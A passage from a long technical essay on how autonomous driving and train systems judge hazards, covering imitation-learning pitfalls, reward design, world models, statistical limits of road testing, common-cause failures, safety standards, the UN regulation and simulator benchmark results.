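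Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, reached a much less favorable result for actions such as steering. A model can't match an expert's steering angle exactly, as it could a chess move, so it can't meet the condition that the more favorable theorems require. Errors can then grow exponentially with T, even in a system that settles by itself after a disturbance. The result applies to models that respond smoothly and without randomness and learn only from recordings. Planning several actions at once can avoid the problem, as can recordings that cover a wide enough range of situations. For a car, they would have to include positions that good drivers seldom get into.

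### Braking because the brake light is on

A model can also learn to copy the right action from the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of two identical networks trained on the same recordings. The first network's input shows the windscreen and the dashboard, where an indicator lights up as soon as the driver brakes. The second network's input is the same picture with the dashboard masked. Both achieve a low training error, but only the second drives well. The first has learned to brake when the indicator is on, and on the road the indicator stays off until the network brakes.

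If a driver brakes for four seconds and the camera records five frames a second, the brake indicator is on in nearly all of those 20 frames. The model could learn that the pedestrian caused the braking only from the moment when it begins. If the model instead learns to treat the indicator as the reason to brake, testing on other recordings doesn't expose the error, because the indicator is on during braking there too.

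Giving the model more information can therefore make it drive worse. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V that compared two models, one of which also received the car's past positions. That model predicted recorded driving better but averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other, though both figures varied widely. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes a common form of this error, in which the model mostly repeats its previous action. This works on an open road but fails in an emergency, when the right action suddenly changes.

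As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose training a network that can rely on different subsets of its inputs, then finding the right subset by questioning an expert or letting the model drive. Recordings alone are not enough for either test. They also note that it may be impossible to put a human driver into the dangerous situations where the answers matter most.

### What Waymo added to imitation in 2018

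In *ChauffeurNet*, an early large test of plain imitation, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) of Waymo trained a planner on about 26 million examples from 60 days of expert driving. A separate perception system gave the model a top-down picture of the road, traffic lights and other road users, so the model only had to choose a path. The researchers hid the car's past motion in half of the examples because the model might otherwise have learned to stop at a stop sign only when the car was already slowing down.

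In simulation, the copying model handled stop signs, red lights and keeping in lane. But in 20 variations of a scene where a parked car partly blocked the road, it hit the parked car about half the time and sometimes got stuck behind it. In 20 variations of another scene, its car approached a bend off-centre and at an angle, and the model never recovered.

Bansal and colleagues responded by altering the recordings. They shifted the car by up to half a metre, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to the original route. Some of the altered paths ran into other vehicles or off the road, which the expert drivers had never done. The researchers then added penalties to the loss, including one for collisions:

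L_collision = (1/WH) · Σ B(x, y) · Obj(x, y)

The picture is W by H pixels. B is the predicted probability that the car will cover a pixel, and Obj is 1 where another road user is present and 0 elsewhere. Similar penalties apply when the car leaves the road or strays from the shape of the intended path. The collision penalty depends on the altered recordings because, without them, a model that copies safe drivers well soon stops predicting overlaps and the penalty falls to zero. In the final version, the researchers switched off the imitation loss for a random half of the examples, so only the other terms counted for those examples.

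The loss had thus reintroduced two written rules, "do not hit things" and "stay on the road". The collision formula also ranks crashes, perhaps unintentionally, by adding up pixels, each 20 centimetres across. A pedestrian covers roughly ten pixels and a car about 200, so the formula can penalise running over a pedestrian less than a heavy collision with a car.

The final model recovered from every bad approach to the bend and hit the parked car in only 10 per cent of the variations, some of which left too little time to steer around it. It also drove a real car, although Bansal and colleagues judged it not yet fully competitive with conventional planners. The plain copying model drove much worse than the final model but had a smaller average error when measured against recordings.

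### Labels and near misses

Engineers can label danger explicitly instead of leaving it implicit in drivers' actions. People can rate scenes, as the train drivers did for Müller and Schmidt. Cars with a human supervisor provide another source of labels, because the system can record that something was wrong every time the supervisor takes over. Nebot and Berrio Perez value this source because nobody has to label each frame. However, a takeover shows only that the supervisor was worried, not that harm would have followed.

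Engineers can also have a program search recordings for near misses, which are far more common than crashes. They have to define a near miss, for example as a time to collision below 1.5 seconds, and the model learns the faults of that definition. A model trained with this example would learn to treat tailgating at equal speeds as safe.

*Data-Driven Risk Fields for Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes a way to limit this problem. Its labels come from written safety rules, but the model learns only which of two situations is more dangerous, not the rules' numerical scores. A badly chosen coefficient therefore does no harm if the order is still right, but the model will learn any wrong order the rules produce. According to the same paper, other learned risk models often take their labels from whether a space is occupied or from rough hand-made costs, so a label called "risk"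 may contain no human judgement of risk.

Models trained on human rankings can confuse causes with things that merely accompany them. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments by Tien and others that trained models on people's choices between pairs of robot movements. The models made this mistake in all three tasks, even with large numbers of comparisons.

### Inferring a cost from what drivers do

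Drivers constantly trade safety against delay and comfort, but few could say how much weight they give each. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer those weights from their behaviour. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give driving as an example of a task where such trade-offs are hard to write down. Their method assumes that the expert is maximising a weighted sum of known features, which for a car might include speed and the gap to the nearest vehicle. Engineers choose these features and the method learns only their weights from the demonstrations, so it cannot account for a danger that none of the features measures.

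*Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) trains a driving model without listing features. A second network learns to distinguish recorded human driving from the model's driving, and the model receives a reward when the second network classifies its driving as human. This removes almost all written rules, but the reward now measures resemblance to human drivers, so the shortage of emergencies in their records becomes a problem again.

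Even with perfect records, many different weightings of collisions against delay can explain the same behaviour. Suppose a driver accepts two seconds of delay to remove a one in 1,000 risk of a collision, but not to remove a one in a billion risk. The driver must then consider a collision worse than 2,000 seconds of delay but less bad than two billion seconds. Any value in between fits both observations.

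The value assigned to a collision matters in a new situation, such as one where five seconds of delay would remove a one in 100,000 risk of collision. If a collision is as bad as 10,000 seconds of delay, removing the risk justifies a delay of only a tenth of a second, and the car should carry on. If it is as bad as 100 million seconds, removing the risk justifies a delay of 1,000 seconds, and the car should slow down. Observing drivers at intermediate risks would narrow the range of possible values, provided the drivers had judged those risks correctly.

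This is a general problem. A cost function that is zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, so it fits every record. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that observing one agent's behaviour in one environment cannot fully determine its reward, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem "inherently ill-posed". *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a unique answer is often unnecessary, because all the plausible rewards may lead to the same actions. That may well be true in everyday traffic, but the example above shows how it can fail in hazards unlike the recorded ones.

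### Writing the reward

In reinforcement learning, people specify the penalties, and simulated crashes provide the examples of danger that records of human driving lack. *Raw2Drive* presents this as a way to reduce causal confusion and drift into unfamiliar situations, but says such training is difficult with raw sensor data.

A reward can contain a good deal of written judgement. NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded real driving, scores a planned path as follows:

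PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC measures whether the car avoids collisions that would be its fault, and DAC whether it stays on the drivable area. A path that scores zero on either scores zero overall. The remaining terms are progress, time to collision and comfort. Some developers also train on this score, so time to collision, a measure from 1972, still influences learned planners. Similarly, *WorldRFT* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cut collisions in one benchmark from 0.30 to 0.05 per cent by fine-tuning with a reward that accounts for collisions.

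A good reward does not help if the model never tries the right action. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) studied ReCogDrive, a driving model trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement on the NAVSIM score. The reinforcement stage generates a group of candidate paths for each scene and reinforces those that score better than the rest. If all score the same, the model learns nothing from that group. The researchers inserted a pedestrian or a stationary car into the model's path in 300 recorded scenes and had the imitation-trained version generate 32 candidates for each. Only 26.3 per cent of the groups produced any learning signal, and only 1.3 per cent would have reinforced a safe path.

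They also measured how much seeing an inserted object improved the model's plans. At low speeds, with a stationary car two seconds ahead, the share of scenes in which an early version of ReCogDrive produced a safe plan was 10.4 percentage points higher than if it had ignored the car. This gain fell to 4.9 points after imitation training and 3.3 after reinforcement learning. Over the same stages, the model's score on ordinary driving rose from 84.1 to 90.8. The developers also changed the part of the network that outputs the path, which may have caused part of the first drop. Still, the pattern is what the rare-hazard calculation predicts when nearly all the training scenes are uneventful.

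### Forecasting the crash

A learned world model predicts how a scene will change if the vehicle takes a given action. Sun and colleagues use one to evaluate risk without any expert demonstrations. Their system proposes ten possible sequences of steering, throttle and braking, forecasts the result of each over ten time steps, and carries out the one with the lowest cost:

C = Σₖ ηₖ · (−progressₖ + Σⱼ λⱼ · pₖⱼ)

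Here pₖⱼ is the predicted probability of event j at step k, such as a collision or running a traffic sign. The weight λ reflects how serious the event is, and η reduces the influence of later steps, whose forecasts are less certain.

The model has to cause crashes during simulator training to learn to recognise them. It picks some actions at random, some because it predicts a good outcome, and some because it predicts a bad one, and the simulator records the collisions and violations that follow. When Sun and colleagues left out the deliberately bad actions, the share of test routes completed successfully fell from 70 to 62 per cent. Starting with more recorded human driving also made the result slightly worse, which they attribute to the lack of hazards in those records.

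The system needs no expert to copy, but people still have to set its values by hand. Sun and colleagues set λ to 10 for leaving the lane, 15 for violating a traffic sign and 30 for a collision, whether with a pedestrian, a vehicle or a fixed object. If progress is measured in metres, a collision predicted with certainty at one step cancels out 30 metres of progress at that step. They also chose values of η that make a predicted collision from the fourth step on count only an eighth as much as one at the first step. This weighting would suit a train badly, because a train has to brake for hazards that are still far off.

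The forecasts are the other source of error. The model predicted 99 per cent of pedestrian collisions, but about half of its pedestrian alarms were false. It missed 16 per cent of collisions with vehicles. Forecasting 15 steps ahead worked less well than forecasting ten, probably because errors accumulate over more steps.

*Learning from World Feedback* reports that a world model's own uncertainty did not warn of danger in the control task it studied. The paper compared four designs of world model and found that penalising uncertain actions raised the collision rate from 26 to 34 per cent. The signals it used instead included the distance to the nearest obstacle and the time to collision, both of which engineers can specify by hand.

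### What data can supply that rules cannot

The strongest argument for learning is that people can judge many hazards without being able to say how. A train driver may notice something wrong in the way a person stands near the platform edge. A model can learn from that posture without anyone defining it, provided that the camera captures it and the data include the driver's response. Learning also helps with trade-offs, because drivers can show how much room to leave a wobbling cyclist more easily than they can assign a numerical value to each centimetre. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that models trained on millions of hours of driving respond appropriately to emergency vehicles, construction zones and odd pedestrian behaviour, although nobody programmed those responses.

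Theodoridis and colleagues briefly trained ReCogDrive further on scenes with inserted pedestrians and cars. No human had driven these scenes, so the researchers used a formula to calculate the right response, in which the car follows the original path and brakes evenly, at no more than 8 m/s², to stop one metre before the object. The training also included ordinary scenes and scenes where the inserted object stood harmlessly off the path. Across all the test scenes, the gain from seeing the object rose from 0.5 to 41.4 percentage points, while the score on ordinary driving barely changed.

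After the extra training, the model also braked for animals, with a gain of 28.1 points, although the training had included none. A hand-written rule that covered only balls would not have applied to dogs. The researchers adjusted only the part of the network that chooses the path, which suggests that the rest could already recognise a blocked road and that the model had not learned to brake for one. Other models they tested often wrote that the vehicle should stop but planned a path without a stop.

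In this experiment a written rule supplied the response and the network generalised the conditions for using it, but the result was still far from reliable. The researchers took 308 unedited camera scenes with a nearly stationary vehicle ahead and changed only the speed reported to the model, so that a collision was imminent. The share of safe plans rose from 7 to 54 per cent, and in some of the remaining scenes no car could have stopped in time. The test was also open-loop, so it could not show whether the model would have braked harder a moment later.

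## What it takes to show that a learned judgement is safe enough

ReCogDrive failed so often that Theodoridis and colleagues could measure its improvement on a few hundred scenes. An evaluator that is fit to drive without a supervisor has to fail so rarely that a test may contain no failures. Engineers then have to work out how much a test without failures proves about the evaluator's safety.

### The rule of three

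Suppose an evaluator fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it completes n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is close to e^(−np). This chance falls to 5 per cent when np equals the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. After n trials without a failure, one can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that:

p < 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, an evaluator that brakes correctly in all 300 staged emergencies may still fail in one emergency out of a hundred.

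Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, applied this kind of reasoning to American road deaths. Human drivers then caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate was no higher. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the 2025 rate at 1.10, which gives 273 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

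A car exactly as safe as the average driver has only a 5 per cent chance of passing this test by covering the distance without a death, and a car ten times safer has a 74 per cent chance. If one death occurs, the distance needed rises to about 430 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent, rather than only setting an upper limit, requires data that include about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that means driving 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

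The human average is also a debatable target. It includes drunk drivers, motorcyclists and fast rural roads, whereas a robotaxi may work only on city streets. *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, by Topan, Anand and colleagues, notes that developers often demand a rate ten times lower to allow for impaired driving and other uncertainties. That would raise the distance required from 273 million miles to 2.7 billion. NVIDIA sells tools for this kind of safety testing.

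A system can also be safe on average but endanger a particular group. Topan and colleagues repeat Koopman's example of a car that is safer than human drivers overall but whose crashes mostly involve pedestrians in high-visibility vests. A clean record over 273 million miles would be weak evidence of safety around road workers if the cars had rarely encountered any.

Railway engineers often set a target of one dangerous failure in 10⁹ hours for the most critical functions. By the rule of three, a test would need 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one train running continuously, or about 410 years for a thousand trains running 20 hours a day. At 25 mph, one road death per 91 million miles is one per 3.6 million hours. The rail target is nearly 300 times stricter, although it covers dangerous failures of a single function, many of which would not kill anyone.

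### Ways to need less driving

The calculation assumes that the software and driving conditions don't change, and that there is no other evidence about the system. Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability researcher quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, defends the conclusion under these assumptions. If mileage without accidents is the only evidence, it will take a long time to show that the system is safe enough. Developers try to shorten that time in four ways.

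A larger fleet would cover the miles sooner. A contributor to the same mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, asked why the fleet should have only a hundred cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 273 million miles in just over five months and 8.8 billion in 14 years. But a fleet of that size consists of customers' cars, so the public takes the risk before the evidence is available. If a human supervises each car, the record also describes the human and the software together.

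Large fleets also receive frequent updates, and strictly speaking each update restarts the count. If a new version came out every month, these 100,000 cars would drive about 52 million miles on each. A month without a death would show only that the death rate was below 5.8 per 100 million miles, which is five times the human rate. Developers can argue that a small update leaves most behaviour unchanged, but this is hard to prove for a trained network, as ReCogDrive's weakening response to stationary cars showed.

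Developers can also count events less severe than deaths. Kalra and Paddock used a rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so about 1.6 million miles without a crash would be enough to show that a car matches it. But a low crash rate may not mean a low death rate. Human drivers had about 174 reported crashes for every death, and an automated car may have a different ratio. Suppose it avoids most parking scrapes but occasionally fails to detect a lorry across its lane. If it crashes half as often as people do and one crash in 60 is fatal, it kills about 1.6 people per 100 million miles, which is worse than the human rate.

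Simulation could reduce testing the most because it can skip the uneventful miles. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van once in a million miles. If the car handles 3,000 simulated versions of this event without a failure, its failure rate in the event is below one in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates gives less than one such failure in a billion miles, which would take three billion miles to show on the road.

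This multiplication depends on knowing how often the event happens and on the simulator being realistic. Topan and colleagues check realism by replaying a recorded drive in the simulator with the same software and sensor inputs, then measuring where the two results differ. Few recordings contain a near-fatal emergency, so the check is weakest for the events that matter most. Simulation also covers only the events that someone thought to include. If a fatal situation that nobody listed occurs once in 50 million miles, it alone adds two deaths per 100 million miles. A test fleet that drove ten million miles would have an 82 per cent chance of not encountering it.

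Finally, developers can use earlier evidence, such as design reviews or the record of a similar system. If a car is either ten times safer than the average driver or half as safe, a reviewer who starts out undecided needs 220 million miles without a death to become 99 per cent sure that it is the safer kind. A reviewer who was already 90 per cent sure needs only 115 million. Prior evidence nearly halves the driving required here, but a sceptic can reject the 90 per cent starting figure, and the calculation cannot show whether that figure is right.

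### Two channels and the causes they share

A demand is an occasion on which the system has to act, and testing can feasibly demonstrate a failure rate of one in 10⁴ demands. This takes 30,000 demands without a failure. Engineers can try to reach much lower rates by combining two such systems, so that the vehicle is in danger only if both fail. If the two systems fail independently, they fail together once in 10⁴ × 10⁴ = 10⁸ demands. Demonstrating that rate directly would take 300 million demands without a failure, but two tests of 30,000 demands each appear to be enough.

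The saving depends entirely on the two channels failing independently. Suppose one in a hundred of each channel's failures has a cause that disables both, such as dirt on a window that both cameras look through. The channels then fail together about once in 10⁶ demands, a hundred times as often as multiplying their separate failure rates would suggest. For the shared cause to add no more joint failures than the independent failures produce, it would have to occur no more than once in 10⁸ demands. A test of 30,000 demands could not rule out a cause a thousand times more common than that.

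Two channels that share no parts can still fail together, because some situations are hard for both. Suppose one demand in 100 comes in fog, and each channel fails about once in 200 demands in fog and once in 20,000 in clear weather. Each channel's overall failure rate is then about one in 10,000. Even if the channels fail independently of each other in fog, both fail together about once in four million demands, which is 25 times the rate found by multiplying their overall failure rates.

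In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, using ordinary software. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs to the same specification, for a simplified missile-defence decision. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1 per cent of inputs. At least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently, and eight programs failed together on two inputs. Some programmers had made equivalent mistakes, and others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs.

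The experiment shows that using separate teams is not enough to justify multiplying the failure rates. A second channel may still be useful, since most failures affected only one program at a time.

Trained models can also make the same errors because they share public datasets, pretrained networks and labelling habits. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, compared which individual images different classifiers got wrong. Image-recognition networks with different designs made remarkably similar errors, while their agreement with human errors was little better than chance. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, found that models' errors were less correlated the more their training methods differed. Larger changes, such as using a different dataset, reduced the correlation more than a new network design did. Both studies used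 general image recognition, so they do not measure how often models would fail together on road or railway hazards. They do suggest that training the same kind of network twice is a poor way to get an independent check.

Pairing a learned evaluator with a written rule gives more diversity, and some driverless train designs use two dissimilar channels. But if both channels use the same list of detected objects and that list omits a person, neither will brake for that person.

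### Arguing from several kinds of evidence

No single test is sufficient, so developers assemble a safety case from tests, analysis and records of how they built the system. Several standards cover this work, and they differ in what they require of a trained component.

ISO 21448 deals with harm that occurs when a system cannot handle a situation even though nothing has broken. It covers gaps in the specification and "performance insufficiencies", which are technical limits that a particular triggering condition exposes. For example, a camera network may miss pedestrians against low sun. Koopman and Widen describe a search for unknown hazards, and developers can apply the rule of three when they decide whether to end it. If no new type of hazard has appeared in a million miles, new ones may still be appearing as often as once every 333,000 miles.

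ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, requires a safety case for the whole vehicle in its environment, so developers using a learned evaluator have to trace its errors through to their effect on the whole vehicle. The standard strongly recommends adding up the risks from all hazards, since risks that are tolerable individually may be intolerable together. Carmakers following the older ISO 26262 usually judge each hazard separately. UL 4600 also counts damage to property and harm to animals as losses, and gives developers long lists of topics to consider. But it lets the safety case define the acceptable level of risk, which Koopman and Widen point out gives those writing the safety case considerable latitude.

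ISO/PAS 8800 is the document most directly about trained components. According to BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*, it describes safety-related properties of AI systems that developers can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. It concentrates on machine learning but does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. Developers still have to work out what evidence would show that a given network has the required properties.

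*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) shows how that might work, using a driverless regional train as its example. The method starts from a list of known weaknesses of trained models, such as lack of robustness, inaccurate labels and unrealistic synthetic data. "Robustness" is too broad to measure, so developers divide it into robustness to specific conditions, such as fog or heavy rain. For each one they write a requirement that is either met or not, often a threshold on a measured score. Some weaknesses, such as a poor choice of model design, have no useful score, so the requirement might be that a set number of independent experts have reviewed and approved the reasons for the design.

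This makes the argument easy to audit, but meeting every requirement only shows that the listed weaknesses are under control. Schnitzer and colleagues allow for new entries to the list, and warn that a fixed threshold for one component can create false confidence about the whole train. If a network finds 99.9 per cent of people in fog, the effect on safety depends on whether the people it misses are on the platform or between the rails, and whether the train has another way of finding them.

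The list also has to grow when new technology brings new hazards. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) builds a safety case for SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that accepts instructions in words. A person can give such a car a dangerous instruction, which is a hazard that earlier trained driving systems did not have.

In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a group of aviation, rail and car engineers took a more cautious approach (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021). They excluded reinforcement learning and considered only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, which they thought was a reasonable first step towards certification. They also separated three sources of error that a safety argument has to address: the chosen type of model may be unable to represent the right behaviour, the training data may be an unrepresentative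 sample, and the training procedure may settle on a poor solution. Engineers can look for mistakes in conventional code by reading its instructions, but a trained model's behaviour comes mainly from data.

### The UN regulation

The new UN rules are two texts with largely the same technical content. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves vehicle types before sale, including Japan and EU members. It binds the countries that apply it. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for a wider group that includes the United States and China. As Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains, it is a non-binding template that each country can choose to adopt.

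Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026, despite the vote in June. The United Nations notified the member countries of the text on 30 July, which began a six-month period for objections (United Nations, 2026). The regulation will take effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of the countries object.

Both texts apply to systems that do all the driving within their operational design domain, from SAE Level 3 upwards. A manufacturer needs an audited safety management system, an organised process for finding and controlling risks throughout the vehicle's life. It must also submit a safety case and test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. Authorities examine whether its scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions, and may run their own tests. After launch, the manufacturer must monitor the vehicles and report serious events. Session reports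 collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) confirm that the rules rely on these processes more than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

A learned evaluator faces no special requirement, because the draft guidance uses the "competent and careful human driver" as a general comparator, whatever the technology. GlobalAutoRegs records a proposal that manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply this comparator. The manufacturer of an end-to-end car would have to show that the car's hazard judgements reach that driver's level, but would not have to explain how the network makes them.

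In comments to the US regulator, the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) argued that a comparison with a hypothetical driver is insufficient without objective criteria for measuring it. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so a safety case there could go unchecked by anyone outside the company. The organisation wants independent assessment. It also wants reports of miles driven, because crash counts mean little without them.

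The objection is sound, but a numerical threshold for deaths would be no easier to verify before launch, for the reasons Kalra and Paddock gave. Under the UN approach, some of the evidence will come from vehicles already in service. That approach may change soon, as GlobalAutoRegs reports plans for at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

### What a proof adds

Written rules appear to avoid the statistical problem because engineers can prove what the rules do. For example, the proof that a car following RSS never hits the car ahead requires no test miles and covers every combination of speeds and distances, including ones that no fleet will ever meet.

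However, the proof depends on assumptions about the world. One is that the car in front never brakes harder than b_max, which was 8 m/s² in the earlier example. The vehicle in front did not brake nearly that hard in any of Certad and colleagues' 328 cases, but by the rule of three, up to 0.9 per cent of such encounters could still involve braking harder than b_max. Showing that the true rate is below one in a million would take at least three million encounters with no violations. The same limit applies to assumptions about the grip of a train's wheels on wet rails and about the classifier that supplies the rule with its distances.

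Engineers can also prove some properties of trained networks, for example that an output stays the same when each pixel changes by less than a set amount. But they cannot yet prove that a network will brake for anyone about to step off a platform, because nobody can define such a person in terms of pixels.

A proof is still a great advantage because it splits a large uncertainty into smaller ones that engineers can measure separately. They can study how hard cars brake by watching ordinary traffic, without putting an automated vehicle on the road, and the results remain useful after a software update. With an end-to-end model, they have to test the whole system again after each retraining. This advantage applies only to hazards that somebody has written a rule for. RSS has no theorem about the person on the platform, and a rule and a learned evaluator both depend on evidence about what people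 standing there do next.

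## Simulator experiments: written, learned and combined planners compared

A simulator lets researchers test a rule-based planner and a learned one in the same emergency hundreds of times without endangering anyone. Which planner does better depends partly on the test, especially on whether the planner's actions affect the situations it encounters next.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, researchers replay a recorded drive without letting the planner control the car. They have the planner produce a path at each moment and measure how far it is from the one the human driver took. In a closed-loop test, the simulator moves the car along the planned path, and the planner must plan its next path from wherever the car ends up.

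Open-loop tests penalise safe choices that differ from the driver's. If the driver took the left-hand of two free lanes, a planner that picks the right-hand lane scores badly. These tests also hide how small errors compound, because each new prediction starts from the driver's recorded path. A planner can therefore do well in open-loop tests and badly in closed-loop simulation, or the reverse.

nuPlan, a benchmark based on 1,300 hours of real driving, includes both. Its scenarios last 15 seconds. The open-loop score compares planned and recorded positions and headings over the next eight seconds. The closed-loop score rewards progress, comfort, keeping to the speed limit and a long enough time to collision, and it usually falls to zero if the car causes a crash. In one version of the closed-loop test, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. In another version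 they react to it.

### An old formula beats learned planners

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, compared planners on 1,118 nuPlan scenarios. The simplest was the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for following another car that was already more than twenty years old:

acceleration = a · (1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²)

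s* = s₀ + v·T + v·Δv / (2·√(a·b))

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, and s the gap to the vehicle ahead. The desired gap s* grows with speed and with Δv, the rate at which the gap is closing. Engineers choose the maximum acceleration a, the comfortable braking rate b, the minimum gap s₀ and the time gap T.

Suppose a is 1 m/s², b is 2 m/s², v₀ is 15 m/s, s₀ is 2 metres and T is 1.5 seconds. A car travelling at 10 m/s, 34 metres behind another at the same speed, has a desired gap of 17 metres, so it accelerates at about 0.55 m/s². If the vehicle ahead is stationary, the desired gap rises to 52 metres and the car brakes at about 1.6 m/s².

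The table gives the scores, out of 100.

| Planner | Type | Open loop | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | Rules | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 93 | 92 |

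The Intelligent Driver Model had the worst open-loop score but beat all the learned planners in closed loop. PDM-Open had the best open-loop score, although its only inputs were the centre line of its route and its own recent motion, with no information about other road users. A planner can therefore get an excellent open-loop score without being able to evaluate hazards.

Dauner and colleagues built PDM-Closed by extending the old formula. It combines five target speeds with three positions across the lane and simulates each of the 15 combinations for four seconds, assuming that all other road users keep a constant velocity. It picks the combination with the best score for safety, progress and comfort. If that one would still lead to a collision within two seconds, the car makes an emergency stop. A hybrid version won the 2023 nuPlan competition. Its learned part adjusted only the path more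 than two seconds ahead. This raised the open-loop score to 84 but didn't affect the driving, because nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds.

Some features of the test favoured rules. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the paper on the benchmark, points out that the reacting vehicles follow a similar Intelligent Driver Model, which may give a planner based on that model an unfair advantage. The model-based planner also beat the learned planners when the traffic only replayed its recorded movements, though by a smaller margin. PDM-Closed had another advantage because it picked its path using a function that closely resembled the benchmark's own score. All the planners knew the exact position of everything around them, so the test did not cover perception.

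The result is now mainly of historical interest. The learned planners in the comparison were trained to predict what a human driver would do, so the result provides little evidence about planners that learn by trial and error. Three of the paper's four authors later co-wrote CaRL (2025), which trains a planner by reinforcement learning with a simple reward.

Newer benchmarks have also moved to planners that work from sensor data. NAVSIM's score, PDMS, is named after the Predictive Driver Model, the 2023 planner. *DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) lists scores of 88.1 for DiffusionDrive, a learned planner that uses cameras and lidar, and 90.3 for the paper's improved version of it. A planner that keeps its current velocity scores 20.6. These scores can't be compared with the nuPlan scores in the table, because NAVSIM grades four-second plans against traffic that doesn't react.

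### Practising against copies of itself

Gigaflow (Cusumano-Towner and others, 2025) learned to drive without human examples through self-play, in which the model being trained also controls the other road users. *TerraZero* (2026) describes the benefit as an automatic curriculum, because the traffic becomes more competent as the model improves, without anyone designing harder situations by hand.

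According to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), Gigaflow covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in ten days of training. At the American death rate, human drivers would cause about 11 deaths over that distance. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) cites Gigaflow's main result of more than three million simulated kilometres between incidents (collisions or leaving the road). At the crash rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers have one reported crash per 850,000 kilometres.

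The comparison favors Gigaflow, because the model drove among copies of itself and received the positions of other road users as data. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* describes models built with the same general approach, but with different software and several major changes. These models did not reach Gigaflow's performance. The researchers hope to put such a model on the roads of Tartu, Estonia.

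This kind of training uses no human examples, but its reward still contains hand-written terms. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* trained planners with two different rewards. The simpler one had only three terms, which covered reaching the goal, colliding and leaving the road. The other added terms such as comfort and lane alignment. Gigaflow varied the weights on its reward terms during training, so that one model learned many styles of driving.

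Varying the rewards may matter more than training for longer. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* trained planners for up to 100 billion steps with each reward, then tested them in traffic made up of self-play models and in traffic made up of cars following the Intelligent Driver Model. More training did not close the gap in at-fault collisions between the two kinds of traffic. The paper describes Gigaflow's varied rewards as a compelling solution to this problem.

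*SPACeR* (2025) warns that self-play models drift from human behaviour and may be unable to coordinate safely with human drivers. For example, copies of one model could all learn to squeeze through a gap that would make a human driver brake hard, and the simulator would record no incident.

### Tests that a safe driver could pass

A crash in a simulator may not count against the planner, because no driver could avoid some crashes, such as when another car cuts in two metres ahead at high speed. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) generated only situations in which a safe response exists, given how fast the car can brake and accelerate. For example, if a car needs five seconds to clear a junction and a vehicle with priority is approaching at 10 m/s, the car can cross safely if that vehicle is at least 50 metres away, and otherwise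 has to wait. The hardest tests place the other vehicle close to that distance.

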